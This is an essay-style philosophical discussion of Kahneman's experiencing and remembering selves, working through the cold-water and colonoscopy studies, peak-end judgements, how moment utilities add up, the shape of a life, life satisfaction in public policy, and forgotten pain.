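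If the selves are two measurements, we should ask whether they measure the same thing. Two thermometers that disagree about the temperature of a bath cannot both be right, whereas a person's height and weight never contradict each other. Kahneman once took the thermometer view and regarded people's overall judgements of their lives as error-prone reports of how they had felt. He later decided that life satisfaction was "something else entirely". The Texas data are consistent with this. The women's overall evaluations of their lives correlated .38 with their feelings over one day, so each accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the other. (A single day is a small sample of anyone's feelings, which would also lower the correlation.)

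The thermometer comparison fits the cold-water students better than the man who remembers a quarrelsome week for his proposal. When the students said that the long trial had involved less discomfort, they meant to report the same discomfort that they had registered on the meter. The man is judging what the week meant to him, so his daily mood ratings do not refute him.

### What turns on the answer

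Suppose first that there really are two holders of preferences, or at least of interests. An adviser choosing a trial for the student must then divide her concern between them, as she would between two people. She might compromise on fifteen extra seconds of warming water instead of thirty, or alternate between the trials if there were many of them. She would need weights for the two selves, and it is hard to see where they could come from. Equal weights seem arbitrary, and counting every three-second moment as a separate claimant would give the experiencing self, over a lifetime, more than 500 million times the weight of the remembering self.

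She would also have to justify making one party suffer for another's benefit. Within a single life this is usually unproblematic, and people accept a sore arm today to avoid an illness next winter. If the sore arm were somebody else's, she would need that person's consent. Taking the two selves literally therefore makes ordinary prudence look like an imposition on a stranger, which is a reason not to take them literally.

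The experiencing self could have a claim without having preferences. Broome holds that pain is bad whoever has it, and he compares the surgeon's choice with a couple's decision about whether to have a child. Surely everyone would agree, he says, that they should not have a child whose life would be full of pain, and a child who does not yet exist has no preferences. Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects his explanation of why we hesitate to prolong a patient's pain. She offers other readings of the students' preference and argues that each brings out a different value that bears on whether to respect it. Even if Broome is right in that dispute, showing that the experiencing self cannot have preferences would settle little, because its pain could still count directly.

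If there is only one student, with two sources of information, the readings he gave at the time and the impression he still has, then the adviser has nobody to compensate. She has to find out whether either source is wrong, and about what. If the student says that the long trial hurt less in total, she can show him his readings, and if he changes his mind, no part of him has been overruled. His memory could have misled him here without being defective in general, since, as Kahneman points out, a total of pain may matter less for survival than a squirrel's total of stored food.

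This version of the question still needs a standard of correctness, and Read thinks one is hard to find. Kahneman's earlier research compared people's estimates of a quantity with the quantity itself. In the work on experienced utility, an investigator can show that a student misjudged the sum of his discomfort, but to say that he therefore chose the worse trial, she must also judge that the sum is what matters. Read mentions the Vincent van Gogh of legend, whose moments may have been worse on the whole than those of many unremarkable people. Van Gogh might still have preferred his own life, even after seeing a full record of those moments.

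I think the one-person view describes the cold-water experiment better. Most of the students would probably switch to the short trial once they saw the readings and the length of each trial, and for them the disagreement between the two selves was a mistake about the facts. A student who saw everything and still wanted the gentler ending would have one settled preference. The adviser could ask whether he had a good reason for it, but she could no longer argue that he was overruling a second self.

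## The case for the experiencing self

The cold-water students chose the worse trial only if something other than their later opinion makes one trial worse than another. Defenders of the experiencing self say that what counts is how each trial felt while it lasted. Their argument has four steps:

1. How good or bad an episode is for a person depends on how its moments feel to that person.
2. People can report how each moment feels, and an observer can add up the reports.
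3. An episode that contains all the pain of another, plus some more, has a worse total.
4. So a person who judges it the better of the two is wrong.

Step 1 is a claim about value, and no experiment can establish it. Kahneman and colleagues assume it for the cases they discuss. Kahneman and Riis offer some support in a thought experiment about two countries. In one, people say they are dissatisfied with their lives but are consistently cheerful. In the other, people say they are satisfied but are usually sad or angry. Kahneman and Riis expect most people to go by mood when judging which population is better off.

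They are probably right, at least if the stated dissatisfaction is mostly a national habit of speech. They suspect such a habit in France, where people rate their own health much lower than Americans rate theirs but live three years longer. But if the cheerful people were dissatisfied because they had no say in how their country was run, their moods would seem a less complete guide to how they were doing.

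Step 4 is also weaker than it sounds. Kahneman and colleagues say they do not mean to support paternalism, only to reject the argument that we should leave people alone because people generally know what is good for them. They think there are better reasons to leave people alone, such as the value of freedom and the risk that those with the power to coerce will abuse it. An adviser could therefore tell a student that he is wrong about the long trial and still let him choose it.

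### What adding requires

Kahneman and Riis list five conditions for measuring total utility, which they draw from the 1997 analysis:

1. We can trust people's reports of whether a moment is good or bad.
2. A higher rating means a stronger feeling, although the step from 2 to 3 need not be as large as the step from 6 to 7.
3. Ratings are comparable between people.
4. The order in which moment utilities occur does not affect their total (separability).
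5. Every moment counts equally, whenever it occurs (time neutrality).

Sign, intensity and comparability are requirements on the ratings, but separability and time neutrality are principles about value, so we have to test them against cases rather than data.

We can trust the sign of a report only if people can recognise a neutral state. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other. Someone who keeps a hand in each will eventually report that neither hand feels hot or cold. The temperature that feels neutral differs between the hands, but the neutral feeling is the same, so it can serve as a zero point. Mitrouchev doubts that the zero point stays fixed over a lifetime, and imagines a woman who gets less pleasure from tuna once she can afford caviar. But her lower rating may be accurate, because she may really enjoy tuna less. The scale is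 at fault only if she enjoys it as much as before but now rates the same enjoyment lower, and we cannot tell from the ratings alone which has happened.

Ratings that only rank feelings can't be meaningfully added. Kahneman and Riis therefore compare how much time people spend at each level. If, for every level of pain, one patient spends less time above it than another does, she is better off whatever the numbers mean. This comparison doesn't show which procedure is better when one involves brief, severe pain and the other long, mild pain. Suppose procedure A has 5 minutes at a pain of 8 and 20 minutes at 2, and procedure B has 25 minutes at 4. Adding the ratings gives 80 for A and 100 for B, so A looks better. But if a minute at 8 is as bad as four minutes at 4, an 8 should count as 16, which raises A's total to 120 and makes it worse than B.

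Kahneman and colleagues prove that, under their axioms, the ratings can always be rescaled so that their sum ranks episodes correctly. An episode's total utility is then ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where v is the rescaling and v(0) = 0. To find v, someone has to judge how much time at one level is equivalent to a given time at another. If one minute at −5 is as bad as two at −3, then −5 must count twice as much as −3. Health economists make similar judgements when they say that ten years on dialysis are worth eight in perfect health. Kahneman and Riis think that cases like A and B, where the simple comparison fails, are rare. That may be true of whole populations, but patients often have to choose between a short, severe treatment and a long, mild one.

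The judgment that the students made a mistake in the cold-water study needs hardly any of these assumptions. The long trial contains the short one, and the extra thirty seconds are bad whatever value we give to a rating of 7. It doesn't matter whether ratings are comparable between people either, since each student went through both trials. Someone can therefore accept this judgment and still doubt that we can score a month or a life by adding up its moments, which requires much stronger assumptions.

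### The order of events and the order of feelings

Separability means only that the same feelings in a different order have the same total. The order of events can still matter. A rich lunch followed by a hard game of tennis makes a worse afternoon than the tennis followed by the lunch. Kahneman and Riis reply that order matters here because it changes how the events feel. Tennis is much less enjoyable on a full stomach, so its moment utilities are lower, and the sum already reflects that.

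Their other example is a person who wins the lottery in two successive months. Winning $1,000 and then $1,000,000 is better than winning them in the reverse order, because $1,000 gives little joy to a new millionaire. Perhaps someone who has just won the million would need to win $100,000 to get as much joy as an unexpected $1,000 gives when it comes first. If so, and if the million gives the same joy whether it comes first or second, then $1,000 followed by $1,000,000 has the same total utility as $1,000,000 followed by $100,000. This does not seem unreasonable.

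Mitrouchev doubts that the order of experiences leaves their total unchanged. He imagines John, who plays football and then has a beer, and rates them 6 and 7, for a total of 13. If John has the beer first, he rates it 5 and the football −3, because he is running on a full stomach, and the total is 2. Mitrouchev suggests that separability holds only for episodes far enough apart not to influence each other. But John's ratings change, so he has not had the same feelings in a different order, and the example illustrates what Kahneman and Riis say about the tennis.

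The reply limits how an adviser can use the ratings, though. If every effect of order is already in them, she cannot rearrange John's ratings from one afternoon to plan another. She has to measure or predict each sequence separately. Separability justifies adding up feelings that someone has had, but she can't use it to predict how a new combination of events will feel.

Time neutrality gives equal weight to moments that feel equally good, but Kahneman and Riis do not think that all moments of life are equally important. A graduation day matters a great deal because the graduate looks forward to it, remembers it and may live differently because of it. Those effects are counted in the moments when they are felt, so the day itself counts no more than any other day that felt as good.

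Mitrouchev objects that people may reasonably give some times more weight. A man who hates getting up for work and loves playing with his cat in the evening might care more about his evenings. Yet if he rates the mornings −2 and the evenings 7, the evenings already contribute more to the total, and weighting them more heavily would need a further reason. Mitrouchev discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over much milder pain on a Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer more pain. Mitrouchev asks whether we always need reasons for such preferences. Few people would defend the man, however, so it seems fair to ask anyone who weights moments unequally to explain why.

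Time neutrality also makes it clearer why counting moments is appealing in practice. Suppose an evening's drinking gives three pleasant hours and then twelve miserable ones. The total is positive only if the pleasure was, on average, more than four times as intense as the misery. Someone who remembers the intensities but neglects the durations can easily judge such evenings worthwhile. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that something like this happens with addicts who do not regret their addiction. They do not test the idea, but it shows what a retrospective judgment can miss over years, when much more is at stake than half a minute of cold water.

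### Lives that improve and lives that decline

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that a life's value is generally not the sum of its moments, even if we measure every moment correctly. He describes two lives. One goes from a deprived childhood and troubled youth, through years of struggle, to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other goes from a blissful childhood and early triumphs, through a disastrous midlife, to a miserable old age. He stipulates that every moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other, so the sums are equal. He thinks most people would still say that the improving life is better. He claims only that their opinion is reasonable, whereas the additive view rules it out in advance.

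The reply about lunch and tennis does not work here, because Velleman has rearranged the feelings themselves. Kahneman and Riis consider a similar case, in which all we know about a sixty-year-old woman is that she was much happier in either her thirties or her forties. They see no compelling reason why the order should affect how we evaluate her life.

Velleman would partly agree, because he does not think that timing alone matters. He suspects that a politician who knew nothing else about his life would be indifferent between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties. The politician would care much more if he learned that the later success would complete a slow climb and the earlier one would precede a fall. Velleman argues that what matters is how events are related in the story of a life. Suppose that years of hard work end either in an election victory or in a lottery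 win that lets the politician retire. Even if both make him equally well off from then on, the victory rewards his earlier efforts, while the lottery win makes them superfluous.

Velleman makes the same point about a bad marriage. Ten troubled years could lead to divorce and a happy second marriage, or to happiness with the first spouse. The two lives may be equally good day by day, but he thinks we can reasonably prefer the one in which the early efforts paid off.

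The comparison of the improving and declining lives is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the four main periods of the improving life rate 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those of the declining life 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both lives total 20, but the peak-end formula gives the first 8 and the second 5. A reader who judges a described life roughly as people judge film clips will prefer the improving one even if the order has no value in itself. Velleman answers a different suspicion, that readers assume the joys and miseries of adulthood are more intense than those of childhood. He replies that people would say a life that gets better is preferable, other things being equal, but people influenced by an end effect would say the same.

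The election and the lottery are harder to explain away, because the amounts of well-being and their timing are the same in both versions. A defender of the sum can only deny that the difference matters. Another philosopher's chapter, also titled *Well-Being and Time*, does this, holding that we should judge a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad, and that narrative should count only when it affects experience. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds it plausible that lives are better when they slope upwards, but leaves open why. Velleman's cases suggest that part of the answer is whether a person's efforts succeed, which is a fact about events, not about the order of feelings.

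None of this gives much support to the remembered verdict on the cold water, because ninety seconds with a hand in a tub have almost no story. Velleman accepts that the life of someone kept semiconscious and inactive from birth to death would be only as good as the sum of its moments, because it would have virtually no narrative structure. He also holds that what is good for a person at a moment really is good for them, whatever its place in the whole life. By that standard, the pain at second 75 is bad for the student even if it does not make the story of their life any worse.

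Another of his arguments could be a stronger objection to the sum. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, so it cannot care which sequence of moments it has. He thinks nothing can be good in itself for a creature that cannot care about it. Single moments can therefore be good or bad for the cow, but they do not add up to anything, "not even to zero". If the experiencing self were just a string of three-second moments, it would be in the cow's position, and total utility would be neither good nor bad for it.

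The conclusion about the cow is hard to believe. A vet who can perform a painful operation in either a minute or an hour surely has a reason, for the cow's sake, to take the minute. If so, pain can add up for a creature that can't notice it adding up, and Velleman's requirement is too strict, at least for pain.

### What the ratings leave out

Even if the moments of an episode can be added together, the sum may be incomplete. Read proposes two tests for when total utility is a fair standard for comparing episodes. The first, comprehensiveness, requires each rating to capture everything the person feels at that moment. The second, personal independence, requires that the episode could be inserted into a life without changing any other part of it.

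The colonoscopy studies arguably fail the test of comprehensiveness. The patients rated their pain, but Read points out that they may also have felt fear, hope or even curiosity. The cold-water meter was just as narrow. It ran from no pain to intolerable pain, so a student who felt hopeful as the water warmed could not have reported it. These omissions matter for a comparison only if the unrecorded feelings differ between the options. They may have differed a little in the cold-water study, though none of the students described the last thirty seconds as pleasant.

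Personal independence is much harder to satisfy. Read says that he has not been able to think of any episode that satisfies it, and "certainly not painful colonoscopies", because his own still affects him. We can widen the episode to include its after-effects, but he thinks some will always be left out unless the episode covers the whole life. He therefore suspects that total utility is rarely a safe standard, except perhaps for entire lives measured with instruments that do not yet exist.

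This seems too strict if we only want to compare two options. An adviser choosing between two dentists only needs the after-effects of the two visits to be about equal, or an estimate of the difference. The after-effects of the two cold-water trials do differ, since one leaves a milder memory, and we can estimate roughly how much that is worth.

Read's van Gogh example raises a different objection, because it satisfies both tests. Even with a perfect record of his feelings over his whole life, van Gogh might not have wanted a happier, unremarkable one. One reply is that he would have been sacrificing some of his well-being for his paintings, as a parent might for a child. That is possible, but it would be odd to insist on it if he told us that painting made his life go well for him.

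Kahneman had no settled answer to cases like this. In 1999 he wrote that policy should aim to increase objective well-being, which observers calculate from momentary reports, and not satisfaction. The following year he called "objective happiness", his name for the same quantity, only one constituent of a good life. His example was modest, and Van Gogh could have agreed with it: of two equally meaningful and satisfying lives, the cheerful one is better than the sad and tense one.

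Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, argues that we learn some things about a moment only later. She describes feeling elated at a rival's failure and then ashamed of her elation. On reflection, she may decide that she was not really happy at the time, although she accepts that she did feel pleased. Someone who defends summing momentary feelings could say that her shame is unpleasant and lowers the total when she feels it. Alexandrova replies that she is also withdrawing the credit that the earlier pleasure received in the sum, besides reporting that she feels bad now.

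The same can happen in the other direction. A mountaineer may look back on a gruelling expedition and decide that it was as good as life gets, however he rated it on the way up. In a case Alexandrova borrows from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, a woman is happy with a partner and later discovers that he was only using her. She may conclude that she was happy but not doing well, or that she was not even happy. Alexandrova thinks either answer can be justified. She objects that averaging gives every experience the same weight even when the person living the life would not, so its defenders cannot claim that it respects that person's judgement.

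Her examples make a strong case against using the average as a general measure of well-being, but they do not restore the authority of the cold-water students' judgments. The deceived woman has learned something she could not have known during the relationship, whereas the students learned nothing new about the trial in the seven minutes after it, and their verdicts left out its length. A judgment made in hindsight deserves authority when it adds information or applies the person's values, and much less when it only leaves something out.

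Alexandrova would probably accept the distinction. She allows that the sum may be the right measure for painful procedures such as colonoscopies, where sparing people unnecessary pain may matter more than anything else. For cases where more than pain is at stake, she suggests showing people their momentary ratings and inviting them to revise these in light of their values. This is more demanding than a sum or a questionnaire, but people who overruled their ratings would at least know what they were.

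### When a milder memory repays the extra pain

Remembering is also an experience, so a gentler ending could in principle improve later memories enough to outweigh the discomfort it adds. The following estimate is illustrative and uses several assumed values.

The average student's discomfort fell from about 8.3 to 5.7 during the last thirty seconds of the long trial. If it fell steadily, it averaged 7, and the extra pain comes to 30 × 7, or 210 rating-seconds, where one rating-second is a second at a discomfort of 1. The peak-end formula gives a score of about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one, so the memory is milder by 1.4 points. Now suppose that recalling a trial hurts in proportion to its score, and call the proportion k. Then:

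seconds of recollection needed = extra pain ÷ (k × difference in remembered score)

If recalling a trial hurts as much as the remembered score (k = 1), the student breaks even after 210 ÷ 1.4 = 150 seconds. That is surely too quick, since hardly anyone who thinks about cold water feels the pain of having a hand in it. If recalling hurts a tenth as much, he needs 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes. The table also includes the 21 students who felt clear relief, and a colonoscopy patient whose procedure lasts an extra minute at the average final pain of 1.7 and who remembers it as half a point milder.

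| | Extra pain (rating-seconds) | Memory milder by | Recollection needed if k = 1 | Recollection needed if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold water, average student | 210 | 1.4 | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Cold water, students who felt relief | 194 | 2.05 | 1.6 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Colonoscopy, one extra minute | 102 | 0.5 | 3.4 minutes | 34 minutes |

Nobody has measured k in these experiments, and it probably varies a lot between people. The estimate also assumes that the steps on the rating scale are equal in size, and that a person spends the same amount of time thinking about the episode whichever version they had. If a milder memory also comes to mind less often, it makes up for the extra pain sooner. The cold-water estimate leaves out the relief afterwards, which was stronger after the short trial, so including it would make the break-even point later. The colonoscopy figure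 is especially uncertain, because the trial's margin of error for the milder memory puts the break-even point anywhere from 2 to 17 minutes when k = 1.

Still, the estimate suggests that the two experiments deserve different answers. Twenty-five minutes of remembering would take three hundred recollections of five seconds each, and few students will think about the trial that often. For most of them, the long trial was probably the worse choice even counting the memory. The eleven who felt little or no relief gained almost nothing in memory, so it could hardly ever make up for their extra discomfort.

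People can remember a medical procedure for much longer. A patient who thinks about her colonoscopy for five seconds once a week spends 260 seconds a year on it. Her recollections would make up for the extra minute in about nine months if k were 1, and in about eight years if k were 0.1. For a patient like Read, who still doubles up in fear, the extra minute might have prevented more distress than it caused, even counting only what the experiencing self feels. But the doctor cannot know in advance which patients will be like him, and if sedation wipes out a patient's memory of the procedure, no recollection ever makes up for the extra minute.

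## The case for the remembering self

In the colonoscopy estimate, a better memory had value only because it made later moments less unpleasant. But defenders of the remembering self hold that how well a person's life is going depends at least partly on how that person judges it, even if the judgement does not match the sum of the moments. Kahneman at first opposed this idea but later accepted part of it.

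### How Kahneman changed his mind

In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) argued that people answer questions about life satisfaction using mental shortcuts, each with its own bias. On this view, satisfaction surveys poorly estimate what momentary reports measure properly.

Kahneman hoped that momentary reports would also explain why, in surveys, the rich were only slightly more satisfied with their lives than the poor and marriage made little difference. *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill* (Kahneman, 2008) credits a possible explanation to conversations with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. She was convinced that people were happier in California than in most other places, although Californians did not report unusual satisfaction. Perhaps they were used to a pleasant life, expected more of it, and so rated it no higher than other people rated theirs. If the same was true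 of the rich and the married, income and marriage should affect people's feelings during the day more than they affect life satisfaction.

Kahneman and his colleagues tested this by asking women to reconstruct a day in detail. They first compared teachers in top-rated schools with teachers in worse ones, and were so sure of the answer that they misread the results as confirming it. The two groups differed more in their satisfaction with work than in how they felt while working. Later data followed the same pattern, and Kahneman wrote that "we had simply been wrong." Kahneman and Riis report that among the working women in Texas, income correlated .20 with life satisfaction but only .05 with enjoyment over the day.

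These results show that satisfaction and mood have partly different causes, but not which of them matters more. Someone who still held the 1999 view could say that money does less for people than they suppose. Kahneman had another reason for giving up that view, which he and Riis had already stated in 2005. They wrote that evaluations of life are not just flawed indicators of experience, because they influence decisions and because people care deeply about the narrative of their lives. They concluded that well-being has two components, experienced and evaluated, and that researchers should measure both.

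He put the point more strongly in later interviews. In On Being's *Why We Contradict Ourselves and Confound Each Other* (2017), he said he had started out believing that the experiencing self was the reality of life, but had to change his mind because "what people want is not the well-being of their experiencing self". They want good memories, a good opinion of themselves and a good story about their lives. In 2018 he told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that people don't want to be happy in his sense of the word but "want to be satisfied with their life", a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Daniel Kahneman People Don't Want to Be Happy* (2019). Mitrouchev quotes him from the same interview calling experienced happiness an asset that he still thinks is important "but most people aren't interested in".

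Kahneman later corrected the newspaper's headline that he had given up on happiness. In *A conversation with Daniel Kahneman*, recorded in 2022, he says he gave up on it only "as the solution". He did not adopt life evaluation in its place. He had found that his theory of well-being did not match what people wanted for themselves, became "totally puzzled and baffled", and moved on to other work. Frijters (2024) writes in *Happiness fast and slow?* that Kahneman "ended up advocating for life as it is told", which is more than Kahneman claimed.

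Kahneman's evidence about what people want is also fairly thin. He points out that the things that predict life satisfaction, mostly conventional success, are also people's goals. At the 2022 event, the economist Paul Dolan replied that 40% of the few hundred London School of Economics students he had asked would choose day-to-day happiness over high life satisfaction, though he admitted that the sample was not representative. Kahneman answered that he meant long-term decisions, and that he did not even know what maximising experience over the long term would involve.

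In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), Kahneman also argued that memory deserves its weight because it is "the only thing we get to keep". This is a weak reason. Ending does not make a pleasure worthless, and a memory that nobody revisits is hardly something we keep. Kahneman said in the same interview that he almost never goes back to his photographs. He also told the host, the economist Tyler Cowen, that he had maximised neither happiness nor satisfaction in his own life.

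### Whose judgement of a life counts

The stronger argument is that a person's own judgement should settle how well her life is going, or at least carry a lot of weight. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and it would be odd if her life could go well by a standard she rejects. An observer who adds up her moments counts every minute equally, a rule she may not accept. She knows what she cares about, and nobody else seems better placed to say whether her life contains enough of it.

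Life-satisfaction theories develop this thought. Alexandrova takes her example of the deceived woman from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who holds that a person's well-being consists in being happy with her life, which includes both feeling good about it and judging that it meets her standards. He adds that her happiness must be authentic, meaning informed and her own. The deceived woman's happiness is not informed, since the truth about her partner would change her view of her life. If a woman's family taught her from childhood to expect nothing, her happiness may not be her own, even if she knows all the facts.

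Another philosopher, Daniel Haybron, objects that satisfaction is a poor guide to how well a life is going, partly because a person can judge the same life from several standpoints. A nurse might be satisfied when she compares her life with her mother's and dissatisfied when she compares it with her sister's, and there may be no fact about which comparison is correct. Kahneman told Haaretz that satisfaction rests mostly on comparisons, according to Quartz's *Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy*. Haybron also points out that satisfaction can express a virtue. A dying man may say he is satisfied with his life because he thinks it right to be grateful for what he has had, even though he knows his life is going badly.

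The comparisons are not entirely arbitrary. Kahneman's 2008 essay describes a survey of more than 130,000 people in 126 countries, in which a person's life satisfaction correlated over .40 with their country's national income per head. He took this to mean that people everywhere evaluate their lives by a common standard of material prosperity. That eases the worry that satisfaction tracks nothing, but it gives less support to the argument from authority, which needs people to judge by their own standards and not just by a widely shared idea of success.

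Wanting a good life is also different from wanting to be satisfied with one. In a Conversable Economist post, the blogger says he drags himself out of bed each morning to cook his family a hot breakfast. He does not enjoy it, but it gives him satisfaction and fits the story he likes to tell about his life. If he could get the same satisfaction from a false memory of cooking, he would probably refuse, because he wants his family to have breakfast. If so, his satisfaction is better understood as a sign that he is getting what he cares about than as the thing he cares about, and such a sign can be wrong.

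Dolan raises the opposite worry, that people's goals may rest on errors. He became interested in happiness research partly because Kahneman and others had shown how badly people predict their own feelings. If a man wants a promotion at his school because he expects to be more cheerful afterwards, and he turns out to be gloomier, his records of experience show that he was mistaken. But if he wanted the promotion so he could run the school better, being gloomier doesn't show that he was wrong to want it. So the argument from authority is much stronger for what people value than for what they believe will make them happy.

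### Life evaluation in public policy

Frijters mainly describes Kahneman's change of mind, but he also gives a good reason, based on unemployment, for governments to ask people how they judge their lives. Several studies that reconstruct people's days have found that the unemployed feel about as good on average as people with jobs. They are less happy in everything they do, but they spend less time working, which most people enjoy less than their other activities.

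An invented example shows how the two effects can cancel out. An employed woman spends eight waking hours at work, which she rates 2, and eight hours on other things, which she rates 5, so her average is 3.5. An unemployed woman spends all sixteen hours on other things but rates them only 3.5, so her average is the same. A government that relied on this average would conclude that losing a job does no harm. Yet unemployed people are often desperate to find work, and unemployment lowers life satisfaction a great deal. Frijters therefore argues that life satisfaction is consistent with how people behave, while the average of their moments is not.

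The unemployment example is a serious problem for momentary averages, though perhaps partly a problem of measurement. Frijters says that unemployment causes a high degree of mental stress, which people feel. If the reconstructed days miss this stress, a better record might reveal some of the harm. It would probably not reveal all of it, since an unemployed man may also mind that he cannot support his family, even if he doesn't feel bad every hour.

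Kahneman and Riis prefer to compare countries by mood, but they give another reason for governments to pay attention to evaluations. Within one country, dissatisfaction may matter more than mood, because social movements arise when dissatisfied people agree on why they are dissatisfied and what to do about it.

Frijters also sees dangers in relying on the story people tell about their lives. People keep revising it, so a government has to decide whether to count the version they tell at election time or some average over the years. Worse, if only the story matters, changing people's perceptions becomes acceptable policy. A minister could improve the nation's well-being with propaganda, and the false beliefs would count against the policy only if they led to worse stories later. Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed rules this out, and so does the view that people want good lives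 more than good opinions of their lives. A government that adopts life satisfaction as a measure needs one of these restrictions, because otherwise the argument from authority would allow it to manufacture the judgements it treats as authoritative.

### Pain and pleasure that nobody remembers

Forgotten experiences are a hard test for the remembering self, because people later have no judgment of them or only a false one. In his 2010 talk, Kahneman asks his audience whether they would still choose the same holiday if they knew that all their photographs of it would be destroyed and a drug would erase their memories of it. If not, he says, their two selves are in conflict. He reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that losing the memories makes a holiday much less valuable to people, and that some say they would not bother to go.

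Someone who cares only about felt moments would also pay less for the erased holiday, since it brings no pleasant recollections. The lower price therefore supports the remembering self only if the drop is larger than the lost recollections would explain. Suppose a two-week holiday gives a woman 210 waking hours at 2 points above her usual mood, and over the years she would spend 30 hours enjoying the memories, also at 2 points above. The holiday adds 420 points and the memories add 60, so erasing them removes one-eighth of the total. If she would pay only half as much for the erased holiday, something other than the lost recollections must explain most of the drop.

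She may want the holiday to be part of a life that she knows she has lived, which seems a reasonable thing to value. But she may also be failing to imagine how much she would enjoy the two weeks. Kahneman notes that people who would not bother to go seem to care less about their own pleasure than they would about that of a stranger with amnesia. It is hard to believe that two weeks of enjoyment are worth nothing to the person who has them.

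The case for counting forgotten experience is clearer for pain. Dennett (1978), in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, discusses surgery with curare, a drug that paralyses patients without dulling their pain, combined with an amnestic, a drug that prevents them from remembering it. The patient feels every cut, cannot move or complain, and afterwards believes that she slept through the operation. Four kinds of operation are then possible:

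| | Remembers severe pain | Remembers no pain |
|---|---|---|
| **Was in severe pain** | Surgery without an anaesthetic | Surgery with curare and an amnestic |
| **Was not in pain** | Surgery with an anaesthetic, followed by a false memory of agony | Surgery with an anaesthetic |

If only the remembered score counted, paralysing a surgical patient with curare and giving a drug to block the memory would be as good as giving an anaesthetic, and a false memory of agony would be as bad as the agony itself. Hardly anyone believes this. If a hospital offered both drug treatments, most people would pay a good deal for the anaesthetic to avoid pain they were certain to forget.

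A 2013 post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities defends the opposite conclusion. The author argues that once he has forgotten a pain, his mind is in "exactly the same state as if I never had the pain", so there is no difference to worry about. He admits that this view raises awkward questions, such as whether a false memory of a pain should concern him. A larger problem is that he compares only states of mind after the pain has ended. Those may well be identical, but the pain was still felt earlier. By the same reasoning, a painful operation would be no worse than a painless one for a patient who died of an unrelated cause soon afterwards.

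Dennett also reports an anaesthetist's remark that when doctors suspect a patient was awake during surgery, they sometimes give scopolamine, which causes amnesia, "to get us off the hook". The drug may prevent a complaint and spare the patient some bad memories, but the remark is disturbing because the drug doesn't undo the pain.

Adding up moments may be easier to defend for forgotten episodes than for remembered ones. Mitrouchev points out that the order of two experiences plausibly makes no difference if the person becomes amnesic between them, because neither can affect how the other feels. Velleman's objection about the order of events in a life also has less force, since a person cannot build on or redeem an event that has left no trace on her.

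A defender of the remembering self can concede much of this. The patient's verdict that she felt nothing is false, and Sumner's theory does not give authority to uninformed verdicts. If she learned what had happened, she would probably be horrified and judge that the pain counted. But she might shrug and say that it is over and she can't remember it. A theory that relies entirely on her judgement would then imply that the agony was not bad for her. That seems wrong, because a doctor who had withheld the anaesthetic to save money would have harmed her, whatever she said later.

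### Showing people the record

If an uninformed verdict lacks authority, the natural remedy is to inform the person and ask again. Suppose that a student in the cold-water experiment says that the long trial was less uncomfortable and that he would rather repeat it. The experimenter shows him the second-by-second readings from his own discomfort meter and the length of each trial. She then asks him which trial contained more discomfort in total and which he would rather repeat. She needs to ask both questions because the first has a right answer and the second may not.

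If the student says that the long trial contained more discomfort and switches to the short one, his earlier preference was a mistake by his own standard. If he accepts that the long trial hurt more in total and still wants to repeat it, his preference may reflect something he values. He might care about how things end and prefer to take his hand out when the worst is over. He can judge better than students who chose from memory or people who only read a description, because he has felt the water and can see how long each trial lasted.

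Even an informed preference may need a reason. Mitrouchev quotes Parfit's list of reasons that could justify choosing the worse of two pains. The person may see it as a penance, or hope to become tougher, strengthen their will or gain wisdom. A wish for a gentle ending seems closer to these reasons than to indifference to pain on Tuesdays, which Parfit calls irrational, because a person can feel whether an ending is gentle or harsh but can't feel what day it is.

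The result also depends on how the experimenter presents the record. Polishing raises the total discomfort of the dental patient's visit but lowers the average from 4 to 3.4. The shorter visit looks better if the dentist shows her the totals, and the longer one looks better if he shows her the averages, though both summaries are accurate. He could avoid choosing between them by showing her a graph of the ratings, but she may focus on the highest point and the last one.

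People may also stand by a judgment just because they have already given it. The experimenter can check for this by showing half the students the record before they state a preference. If 30% of these students chose the long trial, against 45% of those who had stated a preference first, the difference would suggest that some of the second group were defending an earlier answer rather than a considered value.

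Sometimes a person stands by the verdict because the record leaves something out. The man who proposed to his wife on a quarrelsome holiday could accept that all his poor mood ratings were accurate and still call it the best trip of his life. The student's record, by contrast, covers most of what mattered.

The test is therefore good at exposing mistakes about facts, but it cannot show that an informed preference is correct. Someone who thinks that only felt moments matter can say that the student who knowingly repeats the long trial is still making a worse choice. Replying that his informed judgement settles the matter assumes the argument from authority, and Dennett's patient who is indifferent to her own agony gives us reason to doubt that this argument always holds.

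The test is also much harder to apply to whole lives. Nobody can review every moment of a life, so researchers would have to summarise the life, and people's answers might then depend on the summary. The test is impossible for animals and very young children, although their pain still matters.

### Counting both

Kahneman's settled position, so far as he had one, was that the evaluations of both selves count. In Sam Harris' interview with him, *Thinking about Thinking* (2011), he rejects defining well-being by experienced happiness alone because that ignores people's goals. People seem to care more about achieving their goals than about feeling happy. He also rejects defining it by satisfaction alone, because a cheerful person and a miserable one would then count as equally well off if they were equally satisfied.

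On the mixed view, if two lives are equal in one respect, the one that does better in the other is the better life. A life that does better in both respects is also better. But the view does not settle which life is better when the two evaluations conflict. Other researchers who accept several components of well-being have the same difficulty. Ed Diener, a psychologist who helped found the field, counted life satisfaction, positive feelings and negative feelings as parts of well-being, but according to Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, he never clearly explained how to combine them.

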